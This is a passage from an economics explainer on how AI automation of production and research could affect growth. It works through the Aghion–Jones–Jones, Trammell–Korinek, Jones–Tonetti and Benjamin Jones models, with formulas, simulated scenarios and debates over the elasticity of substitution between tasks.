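If a fixed fraction of research tasks stays human, research capacity approaches the ceiling given earlier, $S(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, as capital accumulates. With 90% automation and σ = 0.5, capacity rises a hundredfold. Technological progress speeds up temporarily, but its long-run growth rate does not change. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite an economy-wide estimate of about one third for returns to research, which corresponds to a β of 3 when λ is 1. At that value, the hundredfold gain would eventually make technology about 4.6 times better than it would otherwise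 have been.

If the human fraction instead shrinks by θ every year, the ceiling itself keeps rising, and technology can grow steadily at

$$g_A=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\sigma}+g_S\right)$$

where $g_S$ is growth in the number of researchers. With θ = 1%, σ = 0.5, β = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, technology grows 4% a year. Without automation, growth would fade to zero.

This formula holds only if capital grows faster than the ceiling on research, which is true if β is below 1. The condition fails when β is 3 and population is constant, because output grows too slowly to supply enough machines for all the newly automated research tasks. Capital becomes the scarce input, and growth fades despite the automation. Making research easier to automate would then help very little in the long run.

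Once research is fully automated, $\dot A=A^{1-\beta}K$. Capital grows roughly in line with output, and output with technology, so the growth rate of technology is roughly proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$. If β is below 1, growth is explosive. In a simplified version that replaces $K$ with $A$, technology becomes infinite after $1/[(1-\beta)g_0]$ years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. That is ten years if β is 0.5 and technology initially grows at 20% a year.

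If β is above 1, even full automation of research doesn't sustain growth without a growing population. With returns of one third, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation raises long-run technology growth only from a third to half of the population growth rate. They expect a temporary burst of faster growth, which might last long enough for AI to automate production as well.

AI might also lower β. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people need ever more time to learn what others already know, and an AI could absorb far more of that knowledge. But if earlier researchers have already made most of the easy discoveries, AI would also face a shortage of them.

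### Why the last tasks matter so much

The same ceiling applies to production when $f$ stays below 1. At σ = 0.5 and 99% automation, even unlimited machines can raise output to at most 10,000 times what people could produce alone with the same technology. With full automation the limit disappears, because machines can then do everything needed to produce more machines. For σ below 1 and a constant population, the main cases are:

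| Production tasks | Research tasks | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction human | Fixed fraction human | Higher output, same long-run growth |
| All human | Human fraction shrinks by θ a year | Steady growth if β is below 1 |
| All human | None human | Explosive if β is below 1, steady if β is 1, fading if β is above 1 |
| None human | All human | Growth rises without limit but never reaches infinite output |
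| None human | None human | Explosive for any β |

Trammell thinks the last row could have been the headline result, and complains that the chapter barely states it. When machines do both production and research, extra output buys more machines for both, and this feedback is strong enough to overcome any constant β.

For planning over a few decades, I think the gap between 99% and 100% matters less than it appears to in the table. In the earlier example, with half the tasks automated and two units of capital per worker, output could still rise 3,750-fold before it reached the ceiling for 99% automation. How quickly the economy could build the machines is a more pressing question.

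The table also assumes that automation proceeds at a pace set from outside. If better technology speeds up automation, growth can explode even though some human tasks always remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the conditions for AI research with fixed numbers of people and chips. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human fraction of research tasks by μ% and raises the work done per chip by η%. Progress explodes if

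$$\lambda\mu>(1-\sigma)\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\eta>\beta$$

The central estimates meet both conditions, though they barely meet the second, and 49% of simulations end in an explosion. These results cover only software research, so they don't show that the wider economy would follow.

### What depends on σ being below 1

At σ = 1, partial automation can be enough for explosive growth. Let $f_Y$ and $f_R$ be the automated fractions of production and research, and let $\eta_Y$ be the percentage rise in output from a 1% improvement in ideas. The condition is

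$$\frac{\eta_Y}{1-f_Y}\cdot\frac{f_R}{\beta}>1$$

The first factor measures how much an improvement in ideas eventually raises the capital stock, and the second measures how much extra capital eventually improves ideas. If $\eta_Y$ is 1 and β is 3, automating 80% of tasks in both activities makes their product 5 × 0.27, or about 1.3, so each round of feedback is larger than the one before. At 70%, below the threshold of 75%, the product is about 0.8 and growth doesn't explode.

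Trammell found an error in the published proof of this condition. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a correct proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and the condition is unchanged.

If σ between research tasks is above 1, researchers aren't essential, and accumulating capital can produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to focus on σ below 1.

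The limits on output and research when humans do a fixed fraction of tasks therefore depend on σ being below 1, and so does the stable capital share under near-complete automation. The results for full automation don't depend on this, because no human work is left for machines to complement.

The model also needs two values of σ, one between production tasks and one between research tasks. Nordhaus's rough estimate of 0.75 is for σ between the outputs of different industries, so it doesn't directly measure either.

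### An imposed path and a single stock of ideas

Aghion and colleagues assume a path for $f$ because, they write, economists don't know enough to model what drives automation. Later researchers have tried to model it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes automation depend on accumulated data, and in one version machines eventually take over every task while capital's share rises. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) let automation respond to the relative costs of machines and people.

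The saving rate is fixed too. Seth Benzell, who reviewed Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, calls this an important oversight. In his models, young workers save for retirement out of their wages, so automation that shifts income to older owners of capital can reduce saving enough to lower future output. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about investors, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth once machines replace labour and keep improving. This doesn't fully resolve Benzell's objection, because they model a single long-lived investor rather than successive generations.

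Incentives could also slow research that still needs people. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovation as two steps, where AI speeds up the first and people do the second. If the first step becomes instant, the next product replaces each new one so quickly that nobody pays for the human step, and growth falls to zero. They add that if speeding up the first step costs money, firms would stop paying for it before growth reached zero.

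The model's biggest limitation for studying uneven progress between fields is that all research adds to a single stock of ideas, $A$. It can't represent a tenfold speed-up in software research separately from progress in biology or energy, and every field has the same β. Yet Trammell and Korinek report returns to research of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, compared with one third for the whole economy. Once research was fully automated, growth would be explosive with returns of 5 but not with returns of one third.

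Aghion and colleagues sketch what would happen if productivity differed between tasks. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while physical laws leave power plants little room for improvement. If AI made productivity infinite in half of all tasks and did nothing for the other half, output would rise at most fourfold at σ = 0.5, even if all workers and machines moved to the slow half.

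They also sketch a link between fields, in which cognitive technology improves itself and speeds up progress in physical technology:

$$\dot A_{\text{physical}}=A_{\text{cognitive}}^{\gamma}\,F(K,L)$$

If γ is positive and cognitive technology explodes, physical progress also accelerates without limit, unless $A_{\text{physical}}$ has a physical ceiling. Aghion and colleagues don't estimate γ or the ceiling, and the equation leaves out the time that experiments and construction take. They therefore show why the link between fast and slow fields matters, but don't measure its strength.

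## How much unlimited software would add in the Jones and Tonetti model

The limits in the 2017 model depend on the fraction of tasks that machines can do, which no statistical agency publishes. Jones and Tonetti restate these limits in terms of the share of GDP that goes to a group of tasks, which economists can estimate from national accounts. Their formula gives how much output would rise if AI made software, or any other kind of work, infinitely productive. They also use seventy years of US data to estimate how fast machines have improved at tasks, and simulate what happens if that continues.

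As in the 2017 model, tasks are complements and all research adds to a single stock of ideas. AI affects both production and research, because research uses ordinary goods and services and so can expand whenever production does.

The newest version is Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper on 23 November. Undated figures below come from the March 2026 draft, which has a first-page warning that the numbers may change.

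### Infinite productivity in 2% of the economy

Suppose a group of tasks receives a share $s$ of GDP and its output rises by a multiple $x$, while the output of every other task stays the same. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output changes from $Y$ to $Y'$ according to

$$\left(\frac{Y'}{Y}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}=s\,x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-s)$$

When σ is below 1, the exponent on $x$ is negative, so that term shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. With infinite productivity it disappears, and

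$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of US GDP. At that share, unlimited software would raise GDP by 0.9% if σ = 0.3, their main value, by 2% if σ = 0.5, and by 6% if σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. In his talks, Jones uses a simpler rule, that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share. This rule is right only for σ near 0.5.

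At σ = 0.5, doubling software output gives half of the 2% GDP gain, and a tenfold increase gives nine tenths of it. Going from ten times as much software to an unlimited amount would add only about 0.2% to GDP.

GDP falls more when software output halves than it rises when software output doubles. At σ = 0.3, halving lowers GDP by 3.3%, while doubling raises it by 0.7%. Jones similarly argues in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since someone who uses AI to damage one essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

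The 2% is a rough figure based on the publishing industry, which includes software firms and earned just under 1.7% of GDP in 2021. The figure leaves out programmers who work for banks, carmakers and hospitals. Including them might double the share, which would roughly double the gain.

The definition of software matters more. If AI writes a program that drives a lorry, the gain counts as transport rather than software, because the program replaces a driver. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider AI that does all cognitive work, defined as anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume that this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive raises GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they report 18%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

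Jones's essay also includes a gain of 19%, but for a larger change. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports this gain when AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that change when σ = 0.2, and with the same σ, unlimited software would add 0.5%.

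### Which elasticity applies

These results depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly between tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend 0.3 with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. The mean estimate in a meta-analysis they cite is 0.3, and two more recent studies find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits because, when machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them for the tasks machines already do and also switch further tasks to machines, and the measured elasticity includes both responses.

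That argument is reasonable for tasks inside a firm, but it applies less well to buyers choosing between finished goods. A household with cheap software may watch films at home instead of going to the theatre, and Nordhaus's elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.75 between industries' outputs fits that kind of choice better. The gain from unlimited software would then be closer to 6% than to 1%, which is still modest.

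### If software's workers and capital move elsewhere

The formula assumes that nothing else changes. But if software needed no inputs, its programmers, offices and computers could do other work. If they use labour and capital in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, moving them raises the output of all other tasks by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Multiplying this by the earlier result gives

$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

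If people move to the tasks that machines can't do, the gain from unlimited software rises from 2% to about 4% at σ = 0.5, and from 0.9% to 2.9% at σ = 0.3. The exponent is the same as in the earlier ceiling on research capacity, where people also moved to those tasks.

The assumption of equal proportions fails for cognitive work, which uses only people. If all cognitive workers moved to physical tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for physical work would double while the number of machines stayed the same. GDP would rise by 48% at σ = 0.3 and by 100% at σ = 0.5. These gains are much larger than 19% and 50%, but they depend on workers moving successfully between very different jobs, such as from accounting to electrical work.

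The same formulas apply to fields where AI speeds up research less. The shares for energy, manufacturing and health in this table are rounded approximations for the United States:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 | Gain at σ = 0.5 if inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Energy | 6% | 2.7% | 6% | 20% | 13% |
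| Manufacturing | 10% | 4.6% | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Health | 18% | 8.9% | 22% | 81% | 49% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% | 100% (workers only) |

The energy and health shares measure spending, while the manufacturing share measures value added. The shares overlap because factories make medicines and refine oil, so the gains shouldn't be added together. Small errors in the shares have little effect on the gains. At σ = 0.5, raising an industry's share by one percentage point of GDP adds between 1.0 and 1.5 points to its gain across the three industries, if inputs don't move between industries.

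Unlimited health care would raise GDP about ten times as much as unlimited software, and much of its benefit would not show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could be worth more than AI's whole effect on growth.

### How machines raised past growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first had to estimate how quickly machines improve compared with people. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines once machines become cheaper. At the moment of the switch both cost the same, so switching adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and people don't. This gives

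$$g_{\text{TFP}}=(z+g_{\text{people}})+s_K\,(g_{\text{machines}}-g_{\text{people}})$$

Here $g_{\text{people}}$ and $g_{\text{machines}}$ are the average rates at which people and machines get better at the tasks they do, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and $z$ is TFP growth from other sources, such as better products.

In US private business, TFP grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the first bracket was at most −0.1% a year. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

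Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which left more workers for each task people still did. At σ = 0.3, this concentration of workers accounts for about 1.43 × 1.7%, or 2.4% a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% gives the limit of −0.1%, which leaves no room for people getting better at individual tasks.

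This step assumes that the tasks machines took over used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people kept. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. If the assumption is wrong, people may have improved faster than Jones and Tonetti estimate.

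In the computer industry, machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people between 1987 and 2017. The industry's TFP grew 12.8% a year, but up to 9.0 points of that came from the first bracket, so much of the growth may reflect better products rather than machines replacing people at tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Without newly automated tasks to offset the Baumol effect, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42% in 2023, and further improvements to machines would have added very little. In software firms, stopping automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later growth.

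The share of growth attributed to automation depends partly on how it is defined. It is zero if only the moment a task switches from people to machines counts, and 87% if all later improvement on the newly automated tasks counts too. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at around half.

### Automation dates from ChatGPT

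No dataset records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate this. They had it list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector, limited to tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers. For private business, the automated fraction rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

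In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and they plan to repeat the queries many times to measure the uncertainty. The printed instructions also need checking, because the prompt about motor vehicles includes an instruction to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated a task.

They tested how much the results change with σ and with the pace of automation:

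| Lower limit on each result | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, private business (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Machines' lead, computers | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Machines' lead, software | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| TFP growth lost without new automation, private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |
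| TFP growth lost, computers | 14% | 20% | 30% | Not reported |
| TFP growth lost, software | 25% | 50% | 95% | Not reported |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Varying σ changes the estimates considerably, but machines stay well ahead of people. Halving the pace of automation nearly removes the lead in private business. Because the estimates are lower limits, the true lead could still be large, but the data would no longer show it. The main historical finding therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation being roughly right.

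### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function in which research takes a constant share of GDP. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, so returns to research are one third. If $Q$ is the stock of ideas, machine productivity at task $i$ is

$$Q^{\kappa}\,h(i)$$

where $h(i)$ is lower for tasks that suit machines less. The exponent κ is about 4.1 if machines everywhere keep improving at the historical rate for private business, and about 10 if they improve at the rate seen in computers. People improve by 0.5% a year in both cases, a value the two economists chose by judgement. Better ideas raise output and speed up automation, and higher output pays for more research.

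Jones and Tonetti consider three alternative assumptions about the hardest tasks. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, 3% of tasks always need people.

At the private-business rate, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend. A gain that large suggests growth would pass 2.5% somewhat before 2075, so the two figures are slightly inconsistent. The three assumptions make no visible difference for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and slows towards 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people.

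If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, but actual US growth did not jump to 4% then. The dates are safer to read as years since machines began improving that fast, with growth reaching nearly 10% after about 20 years and income becoming infinite after about 40.

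The results have changed between versions:

| Version | Private-business rate: income above trend in 2060 | Computer rate: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 19% | – |
| March 2026 draft | 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | 15% | 13% |

In July 2026, the blogger Bayesian Investor also cited 13% by 2040, from a version with σ at 0.2. A lower σ by itself should slow growth, so other inputs must have changed. The fast path has become noticeably faster across versions, but the slow path has stayed slow in all of them.

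### Why the acceleration is slow

In the middle case, the long-run outcome depends on one number, Φ. If research spending rises 1%, Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, counting new ideas, further automation and extra investment in machines:

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left(0.5+\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\kappa\right)$$

With capital's long-run share $s_K$ at 36%, Φ is 0.95 at the private-business rate and 2.06 at the computer rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$ if Φ is below 1, where $n$ is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing 1% a year, growth would settle at 19% a year, but the economy would take a very long time to approach that rate.

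So the "historical" case is almost on the boundary at Φ = 1. Returns to research of 0.36 instead of 0.33 would push Φ above 1, and in the January draft Φ was already above 1. This makes the model unreliable for predicting whether growth eventually explodes. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive, because growth accelerates slowly whether Φ is just below or just above 1.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture. In his essay, Jones also takes seriously a "business as usual" scenario. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, so perhaps each invention only kept growth from slowing and AI will do the same. But he also says in the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak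 links. In an author's note there, he discloses that he became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026 and that the company approached him after the essay had reached the proof stage.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also expect something in between. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10–15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively.

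Bayesian Investor doesn't reject the model's structure but expects at least 30% growth by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Once people are no longer the weak links, a low σ between tasks no longer ties growth to slowly improving human labour. The disagreement is largely about robots, and historical data that end between 2017 and 2023 can't settle it.

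### Whether research can target the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more basic objection to the model's single stock of ideas, which means that each advance raises machine productivity by the same percentage at every task, from writing code to nursing. In reality, companies can choose what to research. The Baumol effect shifts spending to the tasks that remain expensive, which increases the reward for improving them. Research should therefore shift toward those tasks, and growth should accelerate sooner than in the simulations.

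The best reply is that companies already had this incentive to target expensive human work throughout 1950–2023, and Jones and Tonetti fitted $h(i)$ to what happened during that period. Their simulations therefore already include about as much success at targeting bottlenecks as the United States has had. ChatGPT estimated that roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks were automated each year, with the rate slowing slightly after 2000. A bottleneck may persist despite a lot of research because the research is hard. The reward for making health care cheaper has been enormous for decades, yet health care still absorbs a large share of spending.

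This reply is weaker if AI changes how productive such research is. AI that can run a laboratory might make progress on tasks where human researchers got stuck, and a curve fitted to past data wouldn't capture that progress. The computer-rate simulation partly covers this possibility because its machines improve quickly at every task, including the hardest. But it leaves the gaps between tasks unchanged, so it doesn't show what would happen if research closed them.

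Coey also suggests that AI could raise λ or, as Aghion and colleagues noted, lower β. Cutting β from 3 to 2 would raise Φ at the private-business rate from 0.95 to 1.43, well into the explosive range. Adding "digital workers", which he also proposes, would change the model less than it seems to, because an AI worker that firms can buy and that does the same tasks as a person already counts as a machine. The new element would be a sudden jump in machine productivity across many tasks at once.

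In *Data-Driven Automation*, data from some sectors helps only a little in the rest of the economy, so machines can take over a few sectors quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Despite this slow start in most sectors, growth can later explode when tasks are strong complements, because data improves the machines already in use, extends automation to new tasks and doesn't wear out.

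Small annual productivity gains outside software would eventually add more to output than unlimited software. At σ = 0.5, if workers and capital stay where they are, unlimited software is worth about as much as a 2% productivity improvement in everything else. If AI raised productivity growth in the other 98% of the economy by 0.1 points a year, it would match that gain in about 21 years, and the benefits would keep growing.

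## Why AI speeds some research fields more than others in Benjamin Jones's model

Small gains outside software matter only if AI can speed up research there. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) offers a way to estimate that speedup for each field. It models a single field or laboratory with a fixed budget, rather than the economy-wide stock of ideas in the 2017 model he developed with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. It also holds wages and prices constant, which is reasonable while research is only about 3% of the economy.

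### A research budget spread over many tasks

A team designing a cancer drug has to find a harmful mutation, work out the shape of the protein it affects, find a compound that might block the protein, and test that compound on cells, animals and people. In Jones's model, each step is an essential task. The tasks combine as in the 2017 research equation, except that σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks within one field. The paper uses θ = (σ − 1)/σ instead of σ, and its main case is θ = −1, or σ = 0.5.

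People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do a fraction $f$ of them. The team uses a machine only for tasks where it gets more done per dollar than a person would. When a task becomes cheaper, the team spends less on it and spends the savings on other tasks.

Suppose a group of tasks takes a share $s_i$ of the budget today, and AI makes each dollar spent on it $x_i$ times as productive. The research speed-up is then

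$$\text{speed-up}=\left[\sum_i s_i\,x_i^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

This covers both better machines and wider automation, for which the paper has separate formulas. At σ = 0.5, each share is divided by the square root of its improvement, and the result is one over the square of the sum of these quotients.

A field's speed-up therefore depends on how much of its work AI does, how good AI is at that work, and σ. The tasks AI does poorly can greatly limit its overall productivity. If AI becomes 100 times as productive at half of its tasks and no better at the other half, the simple average is about 50, but at σ = 0.5 its overall productivity rises only 3.3-fold. Benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. An exam adds up correct answers, so a score of 98% looks nearly perfect, even though a rocket missing 2% of its parts probably won't fly.

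### Better machines at the tasks they already do

In US and OECD data, about two thirds of research spending goes to labour, so Jones sets the machine share at one third. If machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks, only the human share of two thirds would remain in the formula, and progress would be (2/3)⁻² = 2.25 times as fast.

Much of the other third of the budget pays for buildings, chemicals, electricity and instruments, which AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, five sixths is unaffected and the speed-up falls to 1.44.

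In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) gave a simpler example in which AI becomes infinitely good at half of all research tasks and progress only doubles. The formula above gives a fourfold speed-up if those tasks took half the budget. The talk's example leaves the inputs to the other tasks unchanged, whereas in the paper the team spends the money it saves on the other tasks and gets twice as much of them done. Which figure is right depends on whether extra money can speed up the remaining work.

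### Taking over work that people do now

Much larger speed-ups are possible if AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines take over a quarter of these tasks, the remaining human work accounts for half of the original budget, and the maximum speed-up is 4-fold. If they take over 90%, the remaining human work accounts for one fifteenth of the original budget, and the maximum is 225-fold.

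Jones pays particular attention to a tenfold speed-up because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about 53% of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however capable it is. Beyond that point, wider automation quickly reduces how productive machines need to be. If machines do half of all research tasks today, they must become about 116 times as productive if they take over 60% of the human tasks, but only 11 times as productive if they take over 80%.

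Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Jones's model, adding geniuses could not make progress ten times faster if more than about half of human research tasks had to happen outside the datacentre.

The ceilings of 4 and 225 also assume that microscopes, buildings and chemicals become infinitely productive. If AI makes half of non-labour spending no more productive, one sixth of the original budget stays slow however many human tasks AI takes over. Taking over 90% of human tasks then gives a ceiling of about 18 instead of 225, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 78% of human tasks instead of 53%.

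Automating more tasks speeds up research less if the machines don't also improve. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, they must be about four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. If they took over the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines and people were equally cost-effective, full automation wouldn't speed up research.

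### Software and drug development

Research in pure mathematics or software design is nearly all thinking, writing and checking. Drug development also requires laboratories and trials, and particle physics requires accelerators. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI can do work that now accounts for 95% of research spending in software but only 30% in drug development.

| Field and share of research spending AI can cover | AI 10 times as productive, σ = 0.5 | AI 100 times as productive, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.3 | Unlimited AI, σ = 2/3 |
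|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 95% | 8.1 | 48 | 400 | 72 | 8,000 |
| Drug development, 30% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

With unlimited AI and σ = 0.5, software research speeds up by a factor of 0.05⁻² = 400, and drug research by a factor of 0.7⁻² ≈ 2. AI that is only ten times as productive already provides more than half of the possible gain in drug research. Going from there to unlimited AI makes drug research about 1.3 times as fast and software research about 49 times as fast.

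The software ceiling is very sensitive to σ and to the 5% that AI can't do. If that share were 10%, the ceiling would be 100 instead of 400. The drug ceiling stays between about 1.7 and 2.9 across these values of σ. The model is therefore more useful for showing that experiments limit a field than for predicting how fast a nearly automated field could advance.

Even the drug figure may be too high, because it assumes the company can spend its savings on faster experiments. Doubling the budget of a five-year survival trial doesn't make it finish in two and a half years. If the savings can't speed up the other 70% of the work, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues from the same problem that, as hypotheses become easier to produce, public money does relatively more good when it pays for instruments and other facilities that test them.

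Research on AI itself is further from pure thought than the software example suggests. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to remain a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster in the scenario they discussed. At σ = 0.5, a ceiling of 2 would mean that 71% of the original research budget went to work that AI couldn't improve, and a ceiling of 20 would mean that 22% did.

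How much AI speeds up research also depends on how broadly one defines the goal. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, greatly sped up one kind of biological research. But if finding protein structures took 2% of the cost of developing a drug, making that step free and instant would speed up drug development by only about 4%.

Jones suggests measuring these shares with AI benchmarks. One benchmark, PaperBench, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. In early 2025 the best system could do 21% of this work. That result is now old, and replication leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, such as choosing the question. A benchmark for drug development would also need to cover laboratory work and trials, and to measure each task's cost as well as AI's success rate.

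### The evidence for σ near 0.5

The main estimate comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 paper, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They estimated the typical citation impact of individual researchers and inventors, then compared it with the impact of their teams. A team's impact was usually close to the harmonic average of its members' individual impact. The harmonic average gives more weight to low values, so a star makes up for a weak colleague less than under an ordinary average. For two researchers with scores of 10 and 40, the ordinary average is 25 and the harmonic average is 16.

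They estimated the relationship separately for hundreds of fields and found complementarity in essentially all of them. The median field had a θ of about −1, or a σ of about 0.5.

This evidence is useful, but it concerns people rather than machines, and coauthors and citations are imperfect proxies for tasks and progress. A leading scientist may also give less time to a project with a less successful coauthor, which would worsen the team's result even if the tasks weren't strong complements. Jones recommends a direct test that would vary how much AI or equipment a team has for particular tasks and measure the effect on the result.

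Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and human research labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two appear to be substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that allows for experiments becoming larger as leading AI models grow. Data from four companies over eleven years can't settle which version is right. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Epoch falls back on an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is a very different activity.

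Amdahl's law in computer science offers an analogy. If one part of a program takes 30% of its running time, making that part instant leaves the other 70%, so the whole program runs only about 1.4 times as fast. The same limit applies to research when steps have to happen one after another and extra money can't shorten them, but it doesn't have to apply when a team can run steps side by side or skip some.

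Jones also gives an example from his own field, economics. Inverting a large regression matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up nearly that much. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.5 and 0.75. Before computers, economists spent little of their budget on huge regressions because they couldn't run them. If such calculations took 1% of spending, making them free would speed up research by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by 4% at σ = 0.75, a difference too small to see in the history of economics.

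### When the list of tasks changes

All these ceilings assume that AI changes who does each research task and how well, but not which tasks research requires. History gives reasons to doubt this, because new tools can create new tasks for people. In her published comment on the paper, Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses particle physics, where computing transformed important tasks but, by Jones's account of her argument, people still do a high share of the important work. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also describes how automated gene sequencing created demand for new scientific skills and helped create the discipline of bioinformatics.

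Spending on research machines also fits poorly with a fixed list of machine tasks. At σ = 0.5, if machines kept doing the same tasks, a 100-fold rise in their productivity would cut their share of research spending from a third to about 5%. Computers have improved far more than that, but non-labour spending is still about a third of the total, partly because it includes buildings and materials. Machines have also taken over human tasks, and researchers have found new uses for them. Economists would need to separate these causes before using today's share as a reliable guide to the next few decades.

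New tasks can lower or raise the speed-up. Checking AI's output, for example, adds work. If it doubled the 5% of software research that AI can't do, the ceiling on the speed-up at σ = 0.5 would fall from 400 to 100. AI that reliably checked its own work would avoid much of this. Bioinformatics was also a new task, but people developed it because sequencing let them answer questions they couldn't answer before, and the formula doesn't count the value of answering them.

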